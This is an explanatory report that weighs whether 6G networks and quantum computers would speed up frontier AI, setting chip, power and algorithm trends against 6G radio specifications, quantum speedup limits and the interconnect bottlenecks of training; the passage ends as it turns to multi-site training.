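# Whether 6G Networks and Quantum Computing Would Speed Up Frontier AI, and by How Much

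## What frontier AI progress depends on, and what 6G and quantum computers are

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. In autumn 2026, examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. 6G is the generation of mobile network after 5G, and equipment makers expect to sell the first systems around 2030. A quantum computer calculates with quantum states of matter or light instead of ordinary bits, and investors and governments have put billions of dollars into building a useful one. Either technology could in principle make frontier models improve faster. How much faster depends on what AI progress needs today, and on whether a better radio link or a quantum processor would supply any of it.

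### How developers build a frontier model

A language model is a very long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 685 billion of them, according to *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025).

Training sets those numbers. In pre-training, developers split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. A program measures the error in the prediction, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced it, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this over the whole dataset, which for current language models can contain about 10^13 tokens. Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processors are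 good at it because they do many thousands of multiplications at once.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Some models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count. So a model that uses 500 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26, according to the research institute Epoch AI. No single chip could finish a run that size in a lifetime, so tens of thousands of chips split the work. In the usual method, they pool their results after every step before any of them can continue.

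In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming, and an automatic checker scores each attempt. Training then makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this process to make "reasoning models", which write out long intermediate work before they answer. Each attempt can take thousands of tokens, so reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation to produce text as well as to adjust parameters.

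Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions, such as a chatbot's reply to a customer's question. The model's parameters don't change during inference. Inference needs many of the same chips as training, and it brings in revenue that helps pay for them.

### The inputs, and how fast they grow

Computation, or "compute", is the input people can measure best. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026. The interval on training compute and the figures on the length of runs come from other Epoch AI pages.

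| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | recent trend |
| Length of a training run | 1.4× (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×) | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |

If spending grows 3.5× a year and each dollar buys 1.49× as much compute each year, total compute should grow about 5.2× a year, very close to the measured figure. The figures cover different periods, so the match is partly luck. Still, by this calculation, higher spending by developers accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth (on a logarithmic scale), and better chips for only a quarter.

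That money has to be spent on buildings and electricity. The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which the industry uses as a unit of measurement. The biggest sites now approach a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, and take around two years to build.

Training compute may not keep growing at this pace. It has grown faster than chip sales, and it can do so indefinitely only if the largest runs take a growing share of the world's chips. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the scaling since 2018. But Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months not to be worthwhile, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). After that, they would have to add chips faster or spread a run over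 more sites to keep up the old rate.

Algorithms are the other large input. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes how better algorithms, data quality and training techniques let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Researchers infer the size of this gain by comparing models from different years, and their estimates are imprecise. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to fourteen months. The compute requirement therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

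"Effective compute" is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It grows about 14× a year, which is 5× from hardware and spending multiplied by 2.8× from algorithms. The 14× figure is a rough estimate, because the range for algorithms alone would put growth anywhere from 9× to 26×, and the underlying data end before reasoning models appeared.

Data and researchers are harder to quantify. Gundlach and colleagues say that language models are close to using almost all the data on the web, and expect future models to learn also from synthetic data (text that other models generate) and from experience. Researchers decide which experiments to run, and those experiments need chips. A technology can therefore help AI progress through any of several inputs, but only if that input is scarce.

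### What counts as acceleration

In this report, the acceleration from a technology means how much sooner AI reaches a given level of capability than it would have without that technology. If 6G arrives in 2030 and the models of 2033 are far better than those of 2029, the improvement would not be evidence that 6G helped, because models were already improving quickly before it arrived.

Existing technology would also keep improving without 6G or quantum computers. *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3GPP, the industry partnership that writes mobile specifications, devotes about half of its current round of work to improving 5G. So 6G should be compared with a better 5G than today's. Quantum computers should be compared with ordinary chips, whose computing power per dollar grows about 50% a year, plus whatever the money and physicists devoted to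 quantum computing would have produced elsewhere.

Some improvements are one-off gains, which bring every later milestone forward by a fixed time without changing the yearly rate of progress. Others raise the rate itself, so the time saved keeps growing. One measure of this rate is Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

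- A one-off gain worth 7 points saves six months. It saves six months on a milestone two years away and six months on a milestone ten years away.
- A permanent rise from 14 to 17.5 points a year brings a level 35 points away in 2 years instead of 2.5, and a level 70 points away in 4 years instead of 5.

The rate of progress has changed before. The same index rose by only 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, and its slope more than doubled when reasoning models arrived. But reasoning models came from a new way of training, and training is where capability comes from. A claim that a network or a processor will have a similar effect needs to be supported by a mechanism.

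Building better models is different from giving more people access to existing ones. A rural clinic that gets a fast connection to an AI system in 2031 may benefit greatly, but its connection does not make the best model any better. Wider access can help developers build better models if new users bring in revenue that buys chips, or if their devices produce useful data. The size of that effect has to be shown case by case and cannot be inferred from the number of new users.

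### 6G, and where the radio ends

Two organisations define 6G. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets the overall framework, called IMT-2030, and approves technologies that meet it. 3GPP designs the technology. In *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization*, an article for Samsung Research, Lee compares the ITU to an architect and 3GPP to a builder.

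To see what 6G would change, follow a question from a phone to a chatbot:

1. The phone sends the question by radio to an antenna on a mast or a roof. Traffic in this direction is the uplink.
2. The base station, made up of the antenna's radio unit and the processors behind it, turns the radio signal into ordinary data.
3. The data pass to the core network, which checks the subscription and routes the traffic. The link is usually optical fibre.
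4. The data leave the mobile operator and cross the wired internet to a data centre.
5. Inside the data centre, electrical and optical cables carry the question to the chips that run the model.

The radio access network covers the first two steps. It ends at the interface between the base station and the core network, which Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* lists as a separate item in the design work. 6G also includes a new core network, but it mostly handles control and routing. Another industry makes the cables between AI chips, and developers upgrade them without waiting for a new mobile generation. IEEE ComSoc's *IMT-2030 (“6G”) Minimum Technology Performance Requirements for Radio Interface Technologies* (2026), from a professional society of communications engineers, stresses that the ITU's requirements apply only to the radio interface, so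 the well-known 6G figures describe the link between a device and a base station.

Those numbers first appeared as research targets in the ITU's *Framework and overall objectives of the future development of IMT for 2030* (2023). Peak rate is the highest speed one device can reach under ideal conditions. User-experienced rate is the speed available throughout the coverage area, which matters more to most people. Latency here is only the delay the radio network adds.

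In February 2026 an ITU working party agreed on 20 minimum requirements for a technology to count as 6G. According to ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026), formal approval is due on 1 December 2026, and only ITU members can see the draft until then. The last column below therefore relies on a second-hand account in *6G* (2026) by Soldani, Nahi and colleagues, who work for the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile.

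| Measure | 5G goal | ITU research targets for 6G (2023) | Draft minimum for 6G (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate to the device | 20 Gbit/s | 50, 100 or 200 Gbit/s | 36 Gbit/s |
| User-experienced rate to the device | 100 Mbit/s | 300 or 500 Mbit/s | 300 Mbit/s in dense cities |
| Latency over the radio link | 1 ms | 0.1 to 1 ms | 4 ms, or 1 ms for critical uses |

The draft minimums are much more modest than the targets that still circulate in talks about 6G. The peak rate of 36 Gbit/s is 1.8 times the 5G goal, and the latency for critical uses is no lower than the 5G goal. Ngo and colleagues report the same peak from 3GPP's June 2026 baseline, with 18 Gbit/s on the uplink. Real equipment may beat these minimums, but it may also fall short of them in the field. The ITU says its requirements do not guarantee real-world performance, and it warned in 2023 that a network might not reach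 all the targets at the same time.

Most of 6G's extra speed comes from more spectrum. Ericsson gives 400 MHz as the widest 6G channel, compared with 100 MHz for 5G in the middle frequencies. Otherwise the designers are keeping much of what exists. They plan to run 6G at around 7 GHz from the same masts as 5G, and to match the coverage that 5G gets at 3.5 GHz.

A millisecond saved on the radio link is also a small part of the total delay. Light in fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 km away adds about 10 ms to the round trip, however fast the radio link is.

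"AI-native", a term used for 6G, often means that AI helps to run the network, for example by steering radio beams or predicting faults. 3GPP has also written requirements for inference, where people use AI models over the network. A 400-kilobyte burst for image generation should arrive within 50 ms, which works out to 64 Mbit/s, and a 20-megabyte burst of video within 400 ms, or 400 Mbit/s. The ITU's framework also lists distributed training of AI models among the things that 6G might support, but it gives no model size or target training speed.

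### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition, which is a weighted combination of 0 and 1. The weights are called amplitudes. Squaring the size of each value's amplitude gives the probability that a measurement will return that value. The measurement returns a single 0 or 1 and destroys the superposition, so nobody can read the amplitudes afterward.

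Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Three have eight, and n have 2^n, so fifty qubits have about 10^15. This is the source of the idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. But *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring n qubits yields only about n ordinary bits. You can put a million possible answers into superposition with twenty qubits, but if you then measure them, you get one answer at random, which you could do without a quantum computer.

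What makes the machine useful is that amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative, and so they can cancel. An algorithm has to arrange for the wrong answers to cancel and the right one to build up. Grover's algorithm, a method for searching an unsorted list, shows this with four items:

1. Start with an amplitude of 1/2 on each item. Each has a probability of 1/4, no better than a guess.
2. Apply a test that flips the sign of the correct item. The amplitudes are now −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, and their average is 1/4.
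3. Reflect every amplitude about that average, so that a value a becomes 2 × 1/4 − a. The correct item goes to 1 and the other three go to 0.

A measurement now returns the correct item with certainty after a single use of the test, while an ordinary search may need three. For longer lists, the number of rounds grows with the square root of the list's length. Searching a million items takes about 785 rounds, compared with an average of 500,000 checks in an ordinary search.

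This is a quadratic speedup, which reduces a task of N steps to about √N steps. An exponential speedup reduces it to something like the logarithm of N.

| Ordinary steps (N) | Quadratic speedup (√N) | Exponential speedup (log₂ N) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10^12 | 1,000,000 | 40 |

Exponential speedups are much rarer because they need a problem with the right hidden structure. The best-known example is Shor's algorithm, which finds the prime factors of large numbers and so threatens a common form of encryption. Despite decades of trying, no one has found an efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer. Huang and colleagues describe a quantum method for recommendation systems (the kind that suggest films) that seemed to offer an exponential speedup until researchers found an ordinary algorithm with comparable performance. Loading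 data can also limit the gain. Loading N ordinary numbers into a quantum machine can take about N steps, so even if the calculation then takes only log N steps, it saves little time overall.

Stray heat, radiation and imperfect control constantly cause errors in real qubits. Ordinary computers can correct errors by storing each bit three times and taking a majority vote. If each copy fails 1% of the time, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time. If each copy failed 60% of the time, the vote would make things worse, so the parts have to be fairly reliable to begin with. Quantum computers cannot use this method directly, because it is impossible to copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it destroys it.

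Quantum error correction gets around this by spreading one qubit's information over many physical qubits and measuring only relations between them, such as whether two neighbours agree. These measurements show where an error probably occurred without revealing the stored value. An ordinary computer works out the likely error and corrects for it, repeatedly, during the calculation. The many unreliable physical qubits together form one reliable unit, called a logical qubit. In common designs, each logical qubit takes hundreds of physical qubits or more, so a machine advertised as having many physical qubits can have very few usable ones. A machine that can keep correcting errors through a long calculation is called a fault-tolerant quantum computer.

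Error correction also takes time. Gundlach and colleagues allow a factor of about 100 for it, on top of quantum operations that are already slow. Because each step is slower, a quantum algorithm that needs fewer steps can still take longer to run. The problem size above which it is faster is called the crossover point. If each quantum step takes 1,000 times as long as an ordinary one, the crossover point for a quadratic speedup is a million items, where 1,000 slow steps take as long as 1,000,000 fast ones. For an exponential speedup, it is about 14,000 items. In general, the crossover point for a quadratic speedup is the square of the slowdown. Gundlach and colleagues compare quantum hardware with graphics processors of equal cost and put the slowdown at about 10^13, which makes the crossover point a problem of size about 10^26.

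## The main views on whether 6G and quantum computing would speed up AI

Many informed people expect 6G or quantum computing to matter a great deal to AI, despite the modest targets for 6G and the slowness of quantum hardware. Some are talking about better models and others about wider use or national advantage, and several have a commercial interest in these technologies.

### AI needs the network that 6G would provide

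Think tanks, consultants and chipmakers who favour 6G share most of this argument:

1. AI is moving from chat windows into glasses, cars, drones and robots.
2. These devices send a steady stream of video and sensor readings, and some need an answer within milliseconds.
3. Today's mobile networks mainly carry traffic towards the user, and their delays are too long and too variable.
4. 6G would fix both problems, so the future of AI depends on building it soon.

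Boston Consulting Group (BCG) (2026), in *6G: The Network for the Future of AI and Immersive Connectivity*, gives figures for the second and third steps. Mobile traffic has typically been about 90% downloads and 10% uploads. For common generative AI applications, uploads already make up about 26%, and BCG expects demand for uploads to grow by 20% to 35% a year. Mobile delays are typically 20 to 40 ms, while many of the new uses need less than 10 ms. BCG warns that if several of these uses grow at once, networks could run out of uplink capacity before the end of the decade.

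BCG also makes the most developed claim that 6G would lead to better models. Drones, robots and connected vehicles would collect data from the physical world, 6G would carry it continuously, and developers would use it to train and refine their models. BCG calls this a "real-world data engine for AI". In its account, training still happens in cloud data centres, while phones and base stations run finished models. BCG also accepts that many AI applications can run on improved 5G, and credits 5G with most of the economic gains it projects for 2030 to 2035.

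BCG wrote the report with Qualcomm, which sells mobile chips and licenses wireless patents. Two of the report's requests to governments, for wide new blocks of spectrum and for strong patent protection, would benefit Qualcomm directly.

Matt Pearl, who directs a technology programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a different case in CSIS's *6G and AI*. He traces 6G to two insights about the "diffusion of AI": many more kinds of device will need a connection, and operators have to build networks for peak demand, which comes only a couple of times a day, so the equipment could run AI models the rest of the time. Mobile networks might then become a "distributed and global inference engine", with central data centres keeping a significant role in training.

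Pearl's recommendations are about national competition. He writes that China will lead if the United States and its allies don't. He wants the US government to open large blocks of mid-band spectrum by January 2030 so that American operators can launch 6G when China, India and Europe do. He also wants the government to include telecom companies in its plan to export American AI.

Taylar Rajic and Pearl go further in CSIS's *Spectrum, 6G, and the Future of AI Leadership*, arguing that spectrum policy increasingly resembles AI policy. They mention training once, in a list of activities that rely on fast connections, and don't explain how a mobile network would help. They mainly worry that a spectrum shortage would slow the use of AI in the United States. They point to 5G, when China moved faster on mid-band spectrum and Huawei became one of the world's largest suppliers. CSIS sells no network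 equipment, but it works on security policy, and both essays judge 6G largely by its effect on the contest with China.

NVIDIA has a more direct interest, because it sells base-station processors that can also run AI workloads and leads a coalition of American companies that is developing a 6G network around them. It wants operators to adopt this arrangement, known as AI-RAN (RAN stands for radio access network). NVIDIA's *How AI-Powered Wireless Networks Will Revitalize US Global Leadership in Communications* cites an estimate, without naming its origin, that operators could earn about $5 from inference for every $1 they invest in AI-RAN. NVIDIA lists five advantages of the design (AI services close to users, more efficient networks, new revenue for operators, upgrades through software, and better security), but better AI models are not among them.

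| Claim | Who makes it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Devices will supply physical-world data for training | BCG | Better models |
| Training relies on fast, low-latency connections | CSIS, in passing | Better models |
| AI in cars, robots and glasses needs faster uplinks or shorter delays | BCG, CSIS, NVIDIA | Adoption |
| Mobile networks can run AI models near the user | CSIS, BCG, NVIDIA | Adoption |
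| Operators can earn money from inference | NVIDIA | Adoption |
| Countries that lead in 6G will gain an advantage in AI | CSIS, NVIDIA | National competition |

### Quantum computers will become AI accelerators

The case for quantum computing is more directly about better models. Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven, who founded and leads Google's quantum computing group, expect quantum computing and AI to merge. The argument of Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, runs roughly as follows:

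1. AI has advanced mainly through more data and more computation, and the cost in chips and energy is becoming a problem.
2. A quantum computer with n qubits works on 2^n amplitudes at once.
3. Researchers have proposed a quantum algorithm that would train certain neural networks in far fewer steps.
4. Quantum computers may therefore one day curb the rising cost of training large networks.

The third step rests on comparing how the work grows with the size of the dataset. If a dataset has n examples and the network has about as many parameters, ordinary training passes every example through every parameter. Each pass over the data takes about n² steps, so t passes take about t × n². The quantum method would take about n steps to load the data and then about log n steps per pass, for a total of about n + t × log n. With a trillion examples and ten passes, the ordinary computer would need about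 10^25 steps and the quantum one just over 10^12, nearly all of them for loading. Developers could reuse the loaded data to train other models. These figures don't account for how long each step takes.

Loading the data would need quantum random access memory (QRAM), which lets a quantum computer read stored ordinary data in superposition. Nobody has built QRAM at a useful scale. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to make it both fast enough and protected from errors. They also say nobody knows whether the theoretical advantages of quantum machine learning matter in practice, because today's quantum computers are too small to test them on useful datasets.

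They suggest a second way quantum technology could help AI, which doesn't need QRAM. Google trains its Gemini models across distant data centres, and communication between the sites limits training. For some problems, quantum states of light could carry the necessary information with exponentially less communication. Spiropulu and Neven expect quantum computing and AI to merge well before 2050, when AI will be about 100 years old by their count.

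Haimeng Zhao is also hopeful. In *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a post on the Caltech blog Quantum Frontiers, he describes an April 2026 proof, co-authored with Neven and others, that a small quantum computer can do some basic machine-learning tasks with exponentially less memory. Zhao compares the present with the years before deep learning, when researchers relied on mathematical proofs because they lacked the computing power to experiment. He expects large quantum computers to make the same kind of experimentation possible, and looks forward to "quantum-enhanced AI overpowering classical AI". He adds that the proof doesn't imply any immediate use for large language models.

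Flöther, Mikolon and Longobardi (2025), in *Accelerating the drive towards energy-efficient generative AI with quantum computing algorithms*, go through the life of a language model stage by stage. They offer what they call a very rough assessment:

| Stage | When quantum methods might help | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and encoding text | Long term | Low |
| Main training run | Medium term | Medium |
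| Fine-tuning (adapting a trained model to a task) | Near term | High |
| Running the model | Near term | Medium |

Fine-tuning looks most promising because it sometimes needs only 10 to 100 examples, which a quantum computer could load more easily than a whole training set. The main training run needs far too much data for quantum computers to add value soon. The three also concede that most machine-learning tasks won't benefit drastically in the short term. Two of them work at QuantumBasel, a Swiss centre that promotes business use of quantum computers.

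The trade press often drops these reservations. EE World's *Quantum computing and AI will be a case of 1 + 1 = 3* lists faster training as a key benefit and describes quantum processors as accelerators for heavy calculations, but gives no measurements. Verdict's *Quantum and AI begin to converge in hybrid computing experiments* is more careful, reporting that some researchers think such processors "could eventually" play that role. Live Science's *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer* reports that Multiverse Computing, which sells software for shrinking AI models, claims the first "quantum enhancement" of a production-scale language model.

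Most of these people and companies would gain from a successful quantum industry. Google has been building quantum hardware for years, and Neven (2025), in *We’re scaling quantum computing even faster with Atlantic Quantum*, announced that the team of an MIT-founded hardware start-up was joining the company. AMD, which makes ordinary chips, also plans to invest in the quantum computer developer PsiQuantum, according to Popa (2026) in *AMD plans to invest in PsiQuantum as they team up on quantum*.

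### Chips, power and algorithms are the real limits

Sceptics start from what developers are short of:

1. Frontier models improve when developers get more chips, more electricity and better algorithms.
2. A faster mobile network supplies none of these.
3. A quantum computer would add useful computation only if it did some part of the training faster than ordinary chips, and known algorithms on foreseeable machines won't do that.
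4. So neither technology will change the pace of AI much in the next decade.

Gundlach and colleagues surveyed quantum algorithms that might help with deep learning and found three obstacles. Some algorithms save too few steps to make up for slow quantum hardware, some depend on quantum random access memory (QRAM), and some offer very large savings but only in special cases. They conclude that quantum computers won't have a meaningful effect on deep learning in the next decade or two without a breakthrough. They work at MIT and TU Wien, and their forecast extends an earlier model that one of them, Neil Thompson, helped create, so they have an intellectual stake in it.

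Gundlach's group also describes how its forecast could be wrong. The forecast follows trends in superconducting qubits, the kind Google uses, and machines that calculate with light might be faster. Graphics processors might stop improving in the 2030s. And once reliable quantum computers exist, researchers might discover better algorithms by experimenting on them, as Zhao also hopes. Neither Zhao nor Gundlach's group sees an immediate use for quantum computers in language models, but they differ on how much to expect from algorithms not yet invented.

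Gundlach and colleagues don't discuss 6G. The case against 6G is an inference from what AI developers say they lack. In April 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company didn't have enough computing power for even its two main priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the supply of energy and power the most critical bottleneck, according to a second-hand account in *OpenAI CEO'sundan yapay zeka vurgusu*, from the Turkish business magazine Ekonomist.

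Brockman also said that text models are "going to go to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities). If he is right, developers may not need the physical-world data that BCG's argument depends on.

OpenAI benefits if people see computing power as the limit, because it has to persuade investors and governments to pay for data centres. Altman was speaking at an oil and energy conference in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI announced a partnership with the national oil company.

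### The help would be indirect

A technology could also speed up AI without being used to run the training. Spiropulu and Neven argue that quantum computers will supply data for scientific AI. Models that predict how molecules behave are trained partly on calculations from ordinary computers. Those calculations are unreliable where many electrons interact strongly, which limits the models' accuracy. A quantum computer could simulate the electrons more accurately and so produce better training data.

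Spiropulu and Neven's other examples are proteins and fusion plasmas, which they say quantum computers could simulate. Researchers took fifty years to assemble the database of protein structures behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-predicting AI, and it still has relatively few structures of proteins attached to other molecules or to cell membranes. In fusion research, scientists need to know how a dense plasma slows a fast particle, but the experiments last billionths of a second or less.

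They expect this work to lead to new drugs, designer materials and perhaps fusion reactors. Frontier models would benefit only if a discovery improved something developers use, such as chips or electricity, and factories produced it at scale. The essay doesn't discuss these steps. It also describes AI helping quantum computing, for example by finding errors in quantum calculations, and they expect each field to speed up the other.

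Quantum research has already helped AI indirectly. Multiverse Computing compresses language models using tensor networks, a mathematical tool that physicists developed to simulate quantum systems. This quantum-inspired method runs on ordinary chips, so it doesn't depend on anyone building a useful quantum computer.

The indirect argument for 6G is that it would increase customers' payments to AI developers, who could then buy more chips. Brockman gives the general idea some support when he says that deploying models helps sustain OpenAI's business, and that the company now needs feedback from real use to develop them further. But his example is knowledge work, much of which people do on office connections. The $5 in NVIDIA's estimate would go to mobile operators, and reach AI developers only if operators paid them for models or saved them money on inference.

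### Frontier laboratories' own statements

The only clear statement found from a frontier developer comes from Google, which also builds quantum computers. In the description of a session at its 2026 developer conference, *Building the quantum-AI future with Hartmut Neven and Jeff Dean*, Google says that quantum computing "unlocks new ways for AI models to train", but it doesn't say when or by how much. A news search for a statement by OpenAI on quantum computing found none. The search did not cover Anthropic's views on quantum computing or any laboratory's views on 6G, so statements on those may exist.

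### The facts in dispute

People on all sides agree that 6G could spread AI more widely and that today's quantum computers don't train frontier models. They disagree, or would have to disagree, on these questions:

- Does training a frontier model use a mobile network at any point where a faster one would save time?
- Are frontier models short of data from the physical world, and would 6G deliver useful data that 5G, Wi-Fi or a later upload could not?
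- Can base stations run AI models more cheaply than data centres, and would enough of the savings or revenue reach the companies that train frontier models?
- Can a quantum algorithm train a large network in less time than ordinary chips of the same cost, once loading the data, correcting errors and reading out the result are included?
- Can anyone build QRAM that is large, fast and reliable enough?
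- Do the proofs and small experiments on ordinary data carry over to language models?
- Would quantum simulations lead to better chips or cheaper power, and how long would factories take to adopt them?
- Will either technology arrive while the limits it is supposed to relieve still hold AI back?

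## Whether faster mobile networks could speed up training

CSIS claims in passing that training relies on fast connections. This is right in the sense that the chips in a training run exchange so much data that they often sit idle until it arrives. But most of this traffic is between chips in the same building. Whether 6G could speed up the traffic depends on which links carry it.

### What the chips exchange

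A frontier model is too big for one chip. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, while NVIDIA's Rubin graphics processor has 288 gigabytes of fast memory. Training needs even more memory, because the chips also store gradients (the correction worked out for each parameter) and activations (the intermediate results as text passes through the model). *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 4 to 10 times the size of the model, or 8 to 20 terabytes here.

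Developers therefore split the work, usually in several ways at once. Avesani and colleagues calculate the traffic that each way produces for a small model, with 128 million parameters, on eight processors:

- In data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the whole model and reads different text. After each training step, the chips average their gradients. The message is as large as the model, 256 megabytes in this case, but the chips exchange it only once per step.
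- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers of the model. It passes activations to the chip with the next layers, and gradients come back the other way. Each handover is about 50 megabytes.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the multiplications inside a single layer. They have to combine their partial results twice per layer on the way forward and twice on the way back. On the way forward, that means an exchange of 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds.
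- Expert parallelism is for models in which each token uses only a few specialised blocks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so data for each token travel to an expert and back. Each chip sends about 175 megabytes per layer.

The chips often form a ring to average gradients or combine partial results. Each chip cuts its data into pieces and passes one to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After one lap, each chip holds the finished total for one piece. A second lap gives every chip all the totals. In a large ring, each chip sends nearly twice as much data over both laps as it started with.

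In the tensor-parallel example, each chip would have to send about 88 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds, or 470 Gbit/s. That is 13 times the draft peak rate for 6G, and the example's model is thousands of times smaller than a frontier one. Delay would be as serious a problem. Eight chips in a ring need 14 rounds per exchange. If each round took 1 ms, which is the draft 6G requirement for critical uses, the delays would total 14 ms.

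### How long the updates take to send

Engineers put the most frequent traffic on the fastest links, so they usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server or rack and run pipeline and data parallelism between racks. In a Rubin rack, 72 processors communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection, at 3.6 terabytes per second each. That is twice the speed of the previous generation and four times that of the generation before it. Between racks, each Rubin processor has 1.6 terabits per second. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives 800 gigabits per second for the previous generation's network cards.

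Suppose one copy of the updates for a trillion-parameter model has to cross a single link. At 16 bits per parameter, the copy is 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Sending it takes 20 seconds at 800 gigabits per second. It takes about 9 hours at 500 megabits per second, the higher of the ITU's research targets for the data rate a 6G user would experience.

| Link | Speed | Time to send 2 terabytes |
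|---|---|---|
| NVLink within a Rubin rack | 3.6 terabytes/s, assumed half each way | 1 second |
| Between Rubin racks | 1.6 Tbit/s | 10 seconds |
| Between racks, previous generation | 800 Gbit/s | 20 seconds |
| 6G peak uplink, one device in ideal conditions | 18 Gbit/s | 15 minutes |
| 6G user rate, higher research target | 500 Mbit/s | 9 hours |
| 5G user rate, goal | 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours |
| Typical home broadband upload | 60 Mbit/s | 3 days |

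The figure for home broadband comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which also estimates that DeepSeek V3's training took about 235,000 steps. With ordinary data parallelism, the chips would have to send their updates at every step. At 9 hours per step, this would take about 240 years, compared with about 1,200 years at the 5G goal. 6G would therefore be much faster than 5G but still useless for this purpose.

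Real clusters spread the 2 terabytes across many network cards. If developers shard the model, dividing it among chips, each chip exchanges updates only for its own part. With 1,000 chips per copy, each part is 2 gigabytes, which takes 0.02 seconds at 800 Gbit/s and 32 seconds at 500 Mbit/s. Sharding cuts both times by the same factor, so the wired link is still 1,600 times faster. The 1,000 devices on the radio link would also have to share the capacity of their base stations and exchange activations as well as updates. Some forms of sharding save memory by having chips fetch parameters from one another as needed, which raises total traffic to about 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism.

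Compression reduces the amount of data the chips send. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the 9 hours to a little over 2. If the chips also send only the largest quarter of the values, the time falls to about 33 minutes, ignoring the extra data needed to identify those values. Compression makes the updates less accurate, although the chips can save the discarded part and add it to a later update.

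*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) analyzes a similar case with a much smaller model, in which 64 graphics processors train 1.2 billion parameters over 200 Mbit/s links. Each step takes about 0.1 seconds for computing and 168 seconds for exchanging uncompressed gradients. Pipeline traffic adds 1.9 seconds, even with 95% of the activations left out. Links of 500 Mbit/s would cut the gradient exchange to 67 seconds, but the processors would still be idle more than 99% of the time.

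### How much time large runs lose to communication

Waiting for data takes up a substantial share of training time even on the fastest wired links. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports measurements from one company's production jobs on 384 to 1,664 graphics processors. Across five models, communication took up to 20%, 27%, 43%, 53% and 55% of each training step. If none of that time overlapped with computing, removing it would make the job at 20% run 1.25 times as fast and the job at 55% run 2.2 times as fast.

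Careful engineering can limit the speed lost when training is spread across many processors. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters. On 4,096 processors, the team reached about 80% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. The paper still identifies communication and the software that connects the processors, more than the processors' own speed, as the main limit at that scale.

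The leading American laboratories publish little about their networks, so outsiders don't know the figure for a model like GPT-6 Astra. But the problem should get worse as runs grow. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that in a three-month run of more than about 2 × 10^28 operations, moving data takes more time than calculation. That is 40 times the size of Grok 4's run, and at the recent rate of 5× a year, runs would take a little over two years to grow that much.

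Moving data between AI chips much faster could therefore speed up frontier training considerably, but 6G wouldn't do that. The delays arise inside chips, between chips in a rack and between racks, whereas 6G would connect phones to masts.

### Training across several sites

Developers may need to split training across several sites, because few places can supply several gigawatts of power. They would then have to send updates between distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out what a 10-gigawatt training run would need if spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre.

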